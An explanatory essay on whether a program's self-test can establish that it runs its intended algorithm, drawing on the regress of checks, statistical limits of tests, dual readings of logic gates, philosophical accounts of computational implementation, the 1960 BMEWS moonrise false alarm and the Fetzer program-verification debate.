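# Whether a running program can verify from the inside that it is executing the algorithm it was designed for

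## What a program would have to check about itself

A self-test is a routine in which a running program examines its own code, its own results or the machine that runs it, and reports whether it finds a fault. Personal computers and many medical and industrial controllers run one at start-up. Self-tests catch real faults, but it is harder to say whether one could establish that the program is executing the algorithm its designer intended, because the test depends on what it examines. It runs on the same machine as the rest of the program, is stored in the same memory, and relies on the same conventions to give its output a meaning. Hardware engineers, security researchers, logicians and philosophers have all encountered versions of this problem.

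A small example is a program that computes the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both. Before it accepts any input, it adds up the bytes of its own code and compares the total with a stored number. It then computes the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 and compares the result with the stored answer, 6. If both match, it prints "self-test passed".

A line reporting that a program passed its self-check shows only that the line was printed. A working program would print it, but so would a program that consists of a single print instruction, one in which somebody had altered the code and the stored total together, or one running on a processor whose comparison circuit always reports equality. To conclude that the program works, the reader needs some reason beyond the line itself to think these other cases unlikely.

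### Four ways to go wrong

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that doesn't depend on any particular language or machine. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by dividing the first by the second, keeping the second number and the remainder, and repeating until the remainder is zero. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. A program is text that expresses an algorithm in a language a machine can follow. Implementation is the relation between a physical process and the abstract computation it carries out, and philosophers disagree about what that relation requires.

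A program can implement more than one algorithm. Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, compares two textbook versions of Euclid's algorithm, one that finds each remainder by repeated subtraction and one that does not specify how to find it. Every program that implements the first version also implements the second, but not every program that implements the second implements the first. Both versions give 6 for 48 and 18, and so does a table with the answer typed in, so a self-test that only compares answers cannot show which procedure produced them.

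A specification states what a program should do, and people judge whether the program is correct by comparing it with the specification. When a system disagrees with its specification, engineers normally revise the system, whereas scientists revise a model that disagrees with its target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* takes this contrast from the work of Raymond Turner. It places the specification in a series of levels that runs from somebody's intention through the specification, the algorithm, the source code and the machine code to the physical execution, and an error can enter at any of these levels.

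An inside check is a test that a running program performs on itself, using only its own code, memory and inputs. Its trusted base is the hardware, software and assumptions that must be right for its result to be reliable. This is broader than the security term defined in the NIST glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*, which covers the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. The broader sense matters for self-tests because some of what they rely on, such as the convention that a given voltage stands for 1, is not a component.

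For a program to be executing the algorithm its designer intended, four questions need the answer yes.

The program would have to check that its code is the intended code. Somebody may have replaced it, or a stray error may have changed a byte. The designer may also have written the wrong code in the first place, in which case code that matches the designer's text exactly would still be wrong.

A program would have to check whether the machine carries out its code faithfully. Alan Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which the hardware fails to follow its instructions, from "errors of conclusion", in which the machine follows them perfectly but still fails at its task. The two need different repairs, and a correct program does not prevent errors of functioning.

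A program would have to check that the machine's states mean what the designer meant. Suppose a register holds the pattern 00000110, which stands for 6 in the usual bit order and 96 in the reverse order. If the self-test compares this pattern with a stored copy, the two match under either convention. Seiller makes a similar point about the text of the algorithm, which doesn't specify whether its variables range over whole numbers or polynomials, or what "mod" means.

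*Is the program running in the environment its design assumed?* An algorithm achieves its purpose only under certain preconditions. The divisor program may be running inside an emulator, a program that imitates another machine, or someone may have disconnected and replaced the sensor that supplies its numbers.

The answers can differ, since the code may be genuine while the processor is faulty, or the reverse. In the example, the byte total checks the code, and the trial calculation mostly checks the machine. Neither checks meaning or surroundings, though "self-test passed" sounds as if everything was checked.

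### The regress of checks

The oldest worry about self-testing is that the test itself needs testing, which leads to a regress. Reason (2016) states this compactly in *Consciousness is not a physically provable property*, as part of a longer argument about consciousness, but the regress does not depend on that subject.

1. A machine answers some yes-or-no question about itself by a computation P.
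2. P could be malformed, so that it returns yes when the truth is no. The answer is therefore only as reliable as P.
3. To find out whether P is accurate, the machine applies a further computation P′ to P.
4. P′ is a computation too and could be malformed in its turn, so its verdict needs a check P″, and so on without end.

P cannot close the chain of checks by checking itself. Reason points out that even if P and P′ are the same process, they receive different inputs, and a right answer to one does not guarantee a right answer to the other. A routine that includes its own bytes in the total it computes still relies on itself to add correctly. Two routines that check each other have a similar problem, since both can be wrong in ways that agree.

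Computer scientists meet the same regress when they use a program to prove another program correct. The prover's own correctness is then in question, and it runs on hardware that can fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord reply that a separate proof checker can do the final inspection, and that a checker is small enough to be much easier to verify. This is a good engineering answer because it means trusting a small program instead of a large one, but it doesn't remove the need for trust.

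Reason confines the regress argument to certainty and sets aside any proof that holds only within some limit of confidence. P may have been accurate all along, and Reason concludes only that no computation on the machine can establish this beyond all doubt. The argument also assumes that a verdict counts for nothing until something else has confirmed it. A critic can reject that assumption, since people learn the temperature from a thermometer without first testing the thermometer. Philosophers debate the general issue as epistemic circularity. In practice, the regress doesn't help anyone choose between a careful self-test and a bare print instruction, because it applies equally to both.

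### Two situations with one record

A second argument does not need that premise, and it also shows which faults go undetected. A program's internal record is the complete sequence of states it passes through, including its inputs, intermediate results and output. Any verdict the program reaches is either part of this record or a function of it, so identical records give identical verdicts. If a healthy run and a faulty run produce the same record, the program reaches the same verdict in both, and that verdict is wrong in one of them.

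Adding more checks does not help, even if they inspect one another, because their combined result still depends only on the record. If two situations produce the same record, the checks give the same result in both. Theorists of distributed computing, who study processors that exchange messages, prove many impossibility results this way. For example, if a processor must report a value before any message about it could have arrived, it reports the same thing whether a distant processor wrote 1 or 2, so it is wrong in at least one case.

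However, this argument applies only to faults that leave the record unchanged, and many faults change it. For example, a processor that gets 48 mod 18 wrong will probably fail the trial calculation. Someone who claims that a program cannot detect a certain fault therefore has to show that the fault leaves the record unchanged. This is easy to show for a reversed convention about bits, but it is usually false for a random fault in a chip.

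Most real cases lie in between, since records vary from run to run even on a healthy machine. The statistical form of the argument covers them. Let the healthy machine produce records with one probability distribution and the faulty machine with another. A check amounts to a choice of which records raise an alarm. Its detection rate is the probability that a faulty machine produces one of those records, and its false-alarm rate is the probability that a healthy machine does. A check that always raises an alarm detects every fault and is worthless, so the quantity of interest is the gap between the two rates. The largest gap that any check can reach is the total variation distance between the two distributions:

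$$\max_A \big(P_{\text{faulty}}(A) - P_{\text{healthy}}(A)\big) = \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{faulty}}, P_{\text{healthy}})$$

Here A can be any set of records. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. *A Quantum/Classical Example Oracle Separation for Making Things Up* (2026) gives an equivalent form that is easier to picture. The overlap is the sum, over all records, of the smaller of the two probabilities, and the distance is one minus the overlap. The example that follows uses invented figures.

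| Record | Healthy machine | Faulty machine | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mismatches | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| One mismatch | 8% | 20% | 8% |
| Several mismatches | 2% | 30% | 2% |

The overlap is 60%, so the distance is 0.4. The best check raises an alarm at any mismatch. It detects 50% of faulty machines with a 10% false-alarm rate, a gap of 40 points. A more cautious check, which waits for several mismatches, has a gap of 28 points. Tossing a coin in doubtful cases does not help. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) gives the same maximum when a check may raise its alarm with any probability between 0 and 1.

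The two distributions are identical when the distance between them is zero, so the program can do no better than guess. A perfect check exists in theory when the distance is one, because the distributions do not overlap. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) states in its version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma that for any distance between zero and one, every test has a positive probability of at least one of the two errors.

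### Certainty and evidence

A check that can err may still be worth running. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026) note in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* that total variation determines the lowest possible error when two hypotheses are equally likely beforehand. Faulty and working machines are rarely equally likely, so anyone interpreting a "self-test passed" result also has to consider how common faults are.

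Suppose that 1 machine in 1,000 has a fault, that healthy machines always pass the self-test, and that faulty machines pass it 20% of the time. Out of a million machines, 1,000 are faulty, and 200 of these pass along with all 999,000 healthy ones. A machine that passes is therefore faulty with probability 200 in 999,200, or about 1 in 5,000. This is about a fifth of the original risk, but it is not proof that the machine is healthy.

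If the fault also makes the test pass, for example by jamming the comparison circuit, all 1,000 faulty machines print the same line as the healthy ones. The probability of a fault after a pass is still 1 in 1,000, so the reader has learned nothing about whether the machine is faulty.

A mixture of the two is more realistic, and it limits what repetition can achieve. If each run of the test independently misses a fault 20% of the time, two passes in a row reduce the risk to about 1 in 25,000. But if half of all faults force a pass, a single pass leaves the risk at about 1 in 1,700, and no number of repetitions can reduce it below about 1 in 2,000, because the 500 machines with forced passes pass every time. An independent check, whose failures do not share a cause with the failures it is meant to find, would remove them. A second computer that recalculates the answer may be such a check, unless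 it has the same defective chip.

This shared cause is a different problem from the general limit on testing. Edsger Dijkstra observed that tests can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, since testers can try only finitely many inputs for a finite time. That limit also applies to tests from outside the program, and testers can ease it by trying more inputs, but more inputs don't help against a fault that also corrupts the comparison.

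All these calculations depend on the 20%, which the printed line does not include. Engineers can estimate that figure by planting known faults in sample machines and counting how many pass, although the estimate covers only faults like the ones they planted. A program could store the estimate and calculate the 1 in 5,000 itself, but it would be using the same memory and processor that the test was supposed to examine.

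## A logic gate that can be read as AND or as OR

A logic gate is a circuit that takes one or more binary inputs and produces a binary output. Digital processors consist largely of such gates. Physically, a gate responds to voltages, and engineers decide which voltages stand for 0 and which stand for 1. Such an assignment of abstract values to physical states is called a reading. The register stood for 6 or 96 depending on the reading, in that case the bit order, and a single gate is the smallest example of the same problem.

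*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a two-input gate that works in two voltage ranges, low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) and high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). Its output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If low is 1 and high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
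| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high is 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If low is 1, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes OR. Fresco and colleagues mention that the engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially this example in about 1950. They conclude that it is indeterminate which function the gate computes. But they treat the voltages in the first three columns as an empirical hypothesis about the gate, which somebody with a voltmeter could refute, and not as a matter of choice.

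Logicians have a name for the relation between the two functions. The dual of a function f reverses every input, applies f, and reverses the result:

$$f^*(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\neg f(\neg x_1,\dots,\neg x_n)$$

Exchanging 0 and 1 in a reading negates every input and the output, which turns each function into its dual. The dual of AND is OR, because "not (not a and not b)" is true when at least one of a and b is true. The dual of XOR, which gives 1 when its inputs differ, is XNOR, which gives 1 when they agree. A few functions are their own duals, NOT being the simplest interesting case, and for these the choice of reading makes no difference.

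Self-dual functions are rare. Fresco and colleagues note that only $2^{2^{n-1}}$ of the $2^{2^n}$ Boolean functions of n inputs are self-dual. That is one in four for two inputs and 1 in 65,536 for five. But engineers don't pick functions at random, and one of the most useful circuits in a processor computes a self-dual function.

### Two circuits that add

A half adder adds two binary digits, a and b. Its sum digit is the XOR of the inputs and its carry digit is their AND, so 1 and 1 give a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, which is binary 10, or 2. Reading every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 turns XOR into XNOR and AND into OR. The inputs 1 and 1 now give binary 11, or 3, and 0 and 0 give 1. Under this reading the circuit computes a + b + 1.

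A full adder takes a third input c, the carry from the column to its right. Its sum digit s is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and its carry digit k is 1 when at least two are, so that a + b + c = s + 2k. Reversing the reading replaces each digit x by 1 − x, which gives

$$(1-a)+(1-b)+(1-c)=3-(s+2k)=(1-s)+2(1-k)$$

The reversed digits satisfy the same equation as the original ones, so a full adder computes the same function under both readings. The half adder has an extra 1 under the reversed reading because it behaves like a full adder whose third input is always low, and a low input is then read as 1.

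Engineers can build a full adder from two half adders and an OR gate. The whole circuit is self-dual, although none of its XOR, AND and OR gates is. Under the reversed reading, the same parts are XNOR, OR and AND gates, which reach the same answer by different steps. Knowing which function the circuit computes therefore doesn't settle which algorithm it is executing. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir make the general point that considering the intermediate steps never reduces the indeterminacy, since more than one procedure can produce the same outputs.

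### A self-test on the gate

Suppose an engineer adds a test circuit to the original gate. The circuit applies all four pairs of input voltages, compares each output with a stored voltage, and sets a line marked "pass" high if all four match. If the gate's output is stuck low, the case with two high inputs doesn't match and the line stays low. Because there are only four cases, the test can cover all of them, which is impossible in practice for a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers.

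If the reading is reversed, so that a high voltage means 0 instead of 1, the stored truth table for AND becomes the truth table for OR, and the test compares an OR gate with the right table for an OR gate. The comparison circuit, which under the designer's reading gives 1 when every output matches, now gives 1 when at least one output doesn't match. The high voltage that meant "pass" is now a 0, which means that no fault was found. Both readers correctly conclude that the gate is working, but one takes it to be an AND gate and the other an OR gate.

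Changing the reading doesn't change any voltage, so the program's record is identical under both readings and no further test can tell them apart. The designer can't solve this by storing the sentence "high means 1" in memory, because the stored sentence is also a pattern of voltages and spells those words only under the right reading.

A program can sometimes discover that two parts of a system use different readings. If a sender starts every message with the agreed pattern 1000 and the receiver finds 0111, their conventions differ. The receiver still can't tell which convention the designer intended, but an engineer can look it up in the circuit's documentation.

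### How voltages are grouped, and what the groups stand for

In these examples the voltages fall into two obvious groups, and the only uncertainty is which value each group represents. Papayannopoulos and colleagues distinguish this from uncertainty about how to group the voltages. They describe a device with a low range (0–3 volts), a middle range (4–6 volts) and a high range (7–10 volts). Its output is high when exactly one input is high, low when both inputs are low, and in the middle range otherwise. To describe the device as a binary gate, we have to group the middle range with either the low range or the high range.

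| Grouping | Upper group is 1 | Upper group is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Low and middle together, high apart | XOR | XNOR |
| Low apart, middle and high together | OR | AND |

XOR and OR are not duals, so swapping 0 and 1 doesn't turn one row of the table into the other. Papayannopoulos and colleagues call the choice of row functional indeterminacy and the choice of column interpretative indeterminacy. Interpretative indeterminacy also occurs outside logic. A slide rule's scales add lengths, but because the markings are logarithmic, the user reads the result as a product.

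A check from inside the machine can reveal more about how the voltages are grouped than about which group stands for 1. Suppose the device's output goes to a component that switches at 6.5 volts. The component responds to low and middle voltages in the same way, so a test that goes through it can rule out the grouping that produces OR. The choice of which group stands for 1 has no effect inside the machine for a test to detect. Even the grouping may not be unique, because a second component that switches at 3.5 volts could use the same output at the same time and group the middle voltages with the high ones.

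### Rocks, walls and the simple mapping account

The gate has only a handful of plausible descriptions, but the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical object can count as running almost any program. Their arguments rest on the simple mapping account of implementation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces to Putnam's earlier work. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if its physical states can be mapped to the computation's states so that the physical changes mirror the computational ones.

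Even a rock warming in the morning sun can be read as a NOT gate whose output feeds back into its input. Suppose the rock's temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, which such a gate would also produce.

Searle's best-known example is a wall whose molecules somebody could interpret as running WordStar, an early word processor (Schweizer, 2019, *Computation in Physical Systems*). His reasoning, as *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* (Sprevak, 2012) explains it, is that a typical wall contains more than 10²⁵ moving atoms, so some pattern among them almost certainly has the same structure as the activity in a computer. A critic may ask Searle to produce the pattern, and Putnam's argument gives a method for doing so.

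Putnam takes a finite automaton, an abstract machine with a finite number of states, that goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock's exact microscopic state never repeats, because outside influences such as gravity act on it like a clock. Putnam divides a period of time into four intervals and groups the rock's microscopic states from each interval into a region, which gives r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄. If A means "in r₁ or r₃" and B means "in r₂ or r₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B. The same method works for every finite automaton without inputs or outputs. If the inputs and outputs have to match real physical events, Putnam's conclusion is weaker but still troubling, because a system implements all of the infinitely many automata that would have produced the same output from the same input.

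If this were right, a self-test would be pointless. A broken machine, or even a wall, would be executing the intended algorithm just as a healthy machine would, so a "pass" could never be wrong. Curtis-Trudel gives a similar example about prediction in *Computation in Context*. Whatever path a robot takes through an obstacle course, some path-finding algorithm would have led it that way, and on the simple mapping account the robot implements that algorithm. Nobody could then use the robot's algorithm to predict its path.

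### Causes and counterfactuals

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland, who co-wrote the paper on the gate, argues that Putnam's recipe starts from a finished computation and then divides up the rock's states to fit it, so the person who constructs the mapping does all the computational work. An honest description would fix the mapping before the system runs and keep it unchanged during the run.

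The philosopher David Chalmers adds a causal condition. For every transition in the automaton's table, a system in the corresponding physical state that receives the corresponding input must reliably go into the right next state. This includes transitions that never happen in a particular run, so the condition covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened in other circumstances. Chalmers also requires separate parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the machine. The warming rock fails because it would cool from temperature T in the evening, and because the sun, rather than the rock's own states, causes its changes. The gate passes because its output would be right for all four pairs of inputs, even if it only ever received one.

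The gate meets Chalmers's causal condition both as AND and as OR, because both mappings respect its causal structure and support the same counterfactuals. Chalmers accepts that a system may perform more than one computation and, as Papayannopoulos and colleagues report, doesn't find this alarming. The condition is a reply to Putnam's rock argument, and it was always unlikely to distinguish between dual functions such as AND and OR.

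Sprevak argues that Chalmers's account is not general enough, leaves some key relations unclear, and does not block the triviality arguments. He thinks this matters because cognitive scientists hope to explain minds by the computations that brains perform, and the explanation would be circular if what a brain computes depended on somebody's beliefs and interests. This circularity is less of a worry for a self-test, because anybody who asks whether a machine is executing the intended algorithm already assumes that someone intended it.

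Schweizer challenges the generality of the causal condition with the example of a person computing with pencil and paper. Following a short table of instructions, the person writes out the successive states of a tape, which begins as 01100 and ends as 01110. The page holds a correct run of the machine, but no line on it causes the next one. A defender of Chalmers can answer that the person is part of the system and supplies the causes. Schweizer replies that nobody knows those causes in physical terms and that there is no reason to expect them to mirror the instructions, yet people accept the page as a correct computation just by looking at it. This is persuasive about how people recognise a correct run but less so about machines, because a user who relies on a processor wants to know what it will do with the next input, which a correct page of old results doesn't show.

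### Functions, information and content

Gualtiero Piccinini and others defend a mechanistic account, on which a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have the function of processing certain states according to a rule, in the sense that a heart has the function of pumping blood. Rocks have no functions, so they don't compute. The account is useful here mainly because it makes sense of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a computer that should calculate f malfunctions and gives a different result, then on a purely causal account it has computed some other function g. A mechanist can say that it has failed to compute f, which is what a failed self-test is supposed to report.

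Mechanists disagree about how to treat the two readings. Joe Dewhurst and Dimitri Coelho Mollo hold that whether a gate is an AND gate or an OR gate is not part of its computational identity, and Dewhurst identifies the computation only by physical properties such as voltages. Fresco and colleagues object that, on that view, electrical AND gates that work in different voltage ranges would compute different functions, while some AND gates and OR gates would compute the same one. Piccinini holds that whether the gate computes AND or OR depends on how the system interacts with its immediate surroundings.

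Fresco and colleagues also look beyond the part they are interpreting when they consider brains, which come without a circuit diagram. Locusts have a neurone that helps them escape approaching objects, and its cell body adds incoming signals. If the signals are logarithms, adding them amounts to multiplying the quantities they stand for. The addition alone does not show whether they are logarithms, so a researcher has to study the structures around the cell body.

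However, a part's purpose sometimes fits more than one description. A factory press might have two buttons, each of which produces a high voltage while held down. The gate in the table lets the press move only when both voltages are high, which keeps the operator's hands out of the way. An engineer can describe this as AND ("move if both buttons are pressed") or as OR ("stop if either button is released"). The purpose rules out a gate that moves the press when only one button is down, but it fits both descriptions equally well.

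Piccinini and Neal Anderson later developed a different approach, the robust mapping account, which draws on the physics of information. It requires the physical states to cover all the values in the computation and the physical changes to match the computational ones. Most importantly, each physical state must reveal exactly as much about the course of the computation as the computational state it maps to. The rock fails because its temperature shows whether this is the first 0 or the second, while the symbol 0 doesn't. An ideal gate passes, since 1.2 volts and 1.4 volts lead to the same output. It passes whether it is read as AND or as OR, because relabeling the voltages doesn't change how much they reveal.

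Kersten (2026) reviews *The Physical Signature of Computation*, in which Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini grade implementations. A description is weak if it satisfies only the conditions on states and changes, robust if it also satisfies the condition on information, and strong if an agent could also use it for a computational purpose. Anderson and Piccinini reply to one version of the triviality argument, inspired by Chalmers's work, by showing that it achieves only a weak description. Kersten considers the book a success but wonders whether the older mechanistic account is still needed.

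Oron Shagrir says that the device with three voltage ranges implements every structure its behaviour supports but typically computes only one of them, and that the content of its states determines which. If the output stands for "both buttons are pressed", the gate in the press computes AND. Unlike causes and information, content can distinguish dual functions such as AND and OR. Critics answer that computer scientists define computations without mentioning what the symbols represent, and that it is hard to say which kind of representation matters without already knowing what a computation is.

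### A reading chosen in advance

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, start from what people do with computers. Physicists normally use a theory to predict what a physical system will do. In computing, somebody uses a physical system to predict the result of an abstract process. To add 01 and 10, the user encodes the numbers as voltages, lets the hardware run, and decodes the final voltages as 11. For this to count as computing, four requirements have to hold:

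- People have a well-tested theory of the device.
- The theory comes with a way of encoding inputs and decoding outputs.
- The device has at least one basic operation that turns input states into output states.
- Running the device and then decoding the result gives the answer that the abstract process would have given.

Horsman and colleagues describe "high voltage is 1" as a choice by system designers, and note that a different decoding can produce a different computation while everything else stays the same. For example, if a two-bit adder computes their sum 01 + 10 = 11 with its first carry input low, reading high voltage as 0 and low as 1 turns the sum into 10 + 01 + 1 = 100, or 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 in decimal. Both sums are correct, but the user wanted only one of them. Computing also requires what they call a computational entity, which encodes and decodes the data and need not be human or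 conscious.

Curtis-Trudel accepts for the sake of argument that every system implements every computation, but denies that this makes computation trivial. He borrows a comparison from the logician Gottlob Frege, in which the same pile of playing cards is 52 if somebody is counting cards and 1 if somebody is counting packs. Counting is still meaningful, because there is a right answer once the conversation has established what to count. Similarly, a system implements a computation relative to a labelling scheme, which matches physical states to computational ones, and there can be good reasons for using one scheme rather than another.

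Putnam's recipe looks much less threatening from this point of view, because it needs a new labelling for each automaton, chosen after the rock's history is known. Once somebody has fixed the labelling, the claim that a system computes AND can be false, as it is for a gate whose output is stuck low. This is the most useful reply for self-testing, since a designer does fix the labelling in advance. Schweizer would agree about the practice but draws a more radical conclusion, that computation is a human convention and there is no deeper fact about whether a machine implements an algorithm. A designer can build a test that can fail without settling that disagreement.

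### How much of this a program can reach

The accounts differ over which facts fix the computation, and so over how much of the answer is available to an inside check.

| Account | What fixes the computation | What an inside check can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | Some mapping exists | Nothing worth testing, because the answer is always yes |
| Causal (Chalmers) | How the machine would respond in every state to every input | Its responses in the cases it tries |
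| Mechanistic (Piccinini) | The parts, their organisation and their functions | What the parts do, but not what they are for |
| Robust mapping (Anderson and Piccinini) | The match between physical and computational states, including what each reveals | The binary values, but usually not the exact voltages |
| Semantic (Shagrir) | What the states represent | Little, if representation depends on things outside the machine |
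| Representational (Horsman and colleagues) | A tested theory of the device, with an encoding and a decoding that somebody uses | The steps between encoding and decoding |
| Labelling (Curtis-Trudel) | The machine's behaviour under a chosen labelling | The behaviour, but not the choice of labelling |

On the causal account, a check from the inside can try only some of the possible inputs, so it faces the limit Dijkstra identified for testing: it can reveal errors but cannot prove there are none. The robust mapping account also depends on facts that the hardware is designed to hide from the program. A program receives 1 whether the voltage is 1.05 or 1.45, even if the weaker signal is about to drift out of range. The program can detect such a difference only if it eventually changes a digit.

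The other facts lie outside the machine. A part's function may depend on its history or a designer's plan, and what a state represents may depend on what the machine is connected to. Philosophers have explored this last possibility most fully in thought experiments about thinkers who move to different surroundings. A program can store a description of its purpose and compare its behaviour with it. But the description may be out of date or wrong, and the program can interpret it only by using the states whose interpretation is in question.

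On Dewhurst's and Coelho Mollo's views, the difference between AND and OR is not part of the computation, so a check from the inside could, in principle, establish everything about what the gate computes. It still couldn't confirm the designer's description, "this is an AND gate", because that description goes beyond the computation.

Horsman and colleagues also compare experiments with computing, which reveals an odd feature of self-tests. Experimenters test an uncertain theory with apparatus they already understand from separate tests. In 2011 the OPERA experiment seemed to find neutrinos travelling faster than light, but a cable connected in an unexpected way had produced wrong arrival times. The physicists could look for the fault in their equipment without using the neutrinos, whereas a self-test has to use the processor it is testing.

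## A missile-warning system, a rocket and the limits of proving programs correct

A machine can run the intended code, interpreted as intended, and still fail because its designers were wrong about what it would encounter. An early example comes from the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a group of radar stations that the United States built to detect Soviet missiles. The first station, near Thule in Greenland, began operating on 1 October 1960 and falsely reported an attack four days later.

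Thule's search radars sent out two fan-shaped beams, one above the other, so a rising missile would cross the lower beam and then the upper one. On 5 October the moon rose through both beams and reflected the signals. According to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, this set off a level-five alarm, the highest at the time, at the air defence headquarters in Colorado. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the reported certainty of an attack as 99.9 percent.

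Accounts differ on how the staff recognised the mistake. The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith credits common sense in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He writes that the officers held a conference and judged an attack very unlikely because the system was new, international tension was fairly low and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. According to the official history, the staff recognised the mistake because no predictions of where the missiles would land followed the alarm. Both explanations may be true. Smith relied on newspaper reports collected in a 1972 book, while the history draws on the program's final report. Wright adds that some accounts describe a calm check of the system and others a sense of panic.

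Engineers then blocked the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. More false alarms followed, first from vehicles near the radar reflectors and from test equipment, and then from satellites and their fragments, which crossed both fans as the moon had. Engineers modified the system again in July 1961 because of the satellites. Not planning for the moon's echoes may once have been reasonable. In April 1961 the Pentagon's research and engineering office, DDR&E (1961), noted that only a few years earlier people had considered a radar echo from the moon remarkable.

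### What a proof of correctness compares

Smith asks whether a mathematical proof could have prevented the false alarm. Program verification tries to prove that a program meets its specification, and in the 1980s the US Defense Department was spending millions of dollars on it. Smith argues that a proof would probably not have helped, because of how designers use models.

A model is a simplified description of the part of the world that a program deals with. In one of Smith's examples, the designers of a program that administers drugs might assume that a patient absorbs a drug at a rate proportional to body weight, and ignore the patient's taste in music. Every model has to leave things out, since nobody could calculate with a complete description of the world. Designers write both the specification and the program in the model's terms. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows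 the program will satisfy the specification.

The proof therefore relates two descriptions that depend on the same model. No step in it checks the model against the world, where the program's results affect real patients and missiles. At Thule, the specification might have required an alarm whenever a large object rose through both fans from a certain direction. A program that raised an alarm for the moon would have met that specification, and a proof would have confirmed that it did.

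Smith also points out that a specification can fail to express what its author wanted. Suppose a program must factor a number C, and the specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, the program can return 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification but is useless. If the author adds that neither number may be 1, the program can return −1 and −14. For these reasons, Smith thinks computer scientists should call such proofs demonstrations of "relative consistency" rather than "correctness". He still considers them useful, largely because anyone who tries to write one has to make the model explicit, which often reveals mistakes.

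A check from inside the program has the same limitation. If the computer at Thule had repeated its calculations, or had stored a proof of its own code and checked every line, it would still have confirmed the alarm. Smith extends the point to simulations, which test a program against a model of its surroundings. Only running the program in its real surroundings tests the model itself, and Smith hoped that such a test would never happen for a missile defence system.

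### Fetzer's claim and the replies

Three years after Smith made his argument about the world around the computer, the philosopher James Fetzer made a similar one about the computer itself. He was criticizing a view he found in the work of Tony Hoare, one of the founders of program verification. In a passage quoted in *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport, 2012), Hoare calls programming an exact science, in which people can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it in a given environment.

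Fetzer replied in *Program verification* (1988) that this confuses algorithms with running programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, and people can prove things about it by deduction. A running program is part of a physical system, whose behavior people can know only from experience, which never gives certainty. Fetzer concluded that verification, as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance, "is not even a theoretical possibility".

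The article provoked an angry response. Ten researchers complained in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989) that Fetzer had misrepresented their goal, since program verification doesn't aim at an absolute guarantee. Hoare had made a similar concession in another passage that Rapaport reproduces, saying that even after the program, the compiler and the hardware have been proved correct, confidence in the results is limited by "the reliability of the electronics". But the passage about an exact science contains no such reservation, so Fetzer did not invent the view he attacked.

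The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, accused both sides of confusing a mathematical model with the thing it describes, a mistake he called the Fallacy of Identification. Theorems about programs are theorems about a model. How well they apply to a physical computer depends on how well the model fits it, and nobody can prove that mathematically. The same is true whenever people apply mathematics to the world, yet they can still predict the movements of planets. Barwise thought models of computers were better than most, because people design computers and understand them fairly well.

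Barwise was much less confident about the computer's surroundings. He distinguished a correct program, which computes the intended algorithm, from a correct whole computer system, which carries out its task in the world and therefore also needs a reliable model of its environment and users. He wrote that many bugs in released programs come from situations nobody anticipated rather than from programming errors.

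An omission in Barwise's article shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds of correctness. He had quoted Hoare's passage without the words "in any given environment", and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to correct him. Barwise answered that the missing words did not settle the matter, because "environment" could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer is right that proof is impossible if the word means the surroundings, but if it means the description, proof is possible and only as useful as the description is accurate.

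Other critics have tried to refute Fetzer's claim directly. Ladkin (2019) gives a very short counterexample in *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. Suppose the specification is a logical truth, such as "the program prints 6 or it does not". Every program meets it on any hardware, working or broken, and the proof takes one step. This defeats the claim that nobody can verify any running program. However, this specification allows every outcome, whereas a useful one rules some out, and a hardware fault can produce one of those.

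Selmer Bringsjord, who with Konstantine Arkoudas defended small proof checkers, calls Fetzer's position self-refuting. He compares Fetzer to a person who uses modus tollens to argue that modus tollens is invalid. (Modus tollens is the rule that if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false.) People also follow arguments with their brains, which are physical systems that can fail, so if the possibility of failure ruled out knowledge by deduction, nobody could know that Fetzer's own argument was valid. But Bringsjord accepts the observation behind the argument, that physical causes are never perfectly reliable, and calls it a seminal insight.

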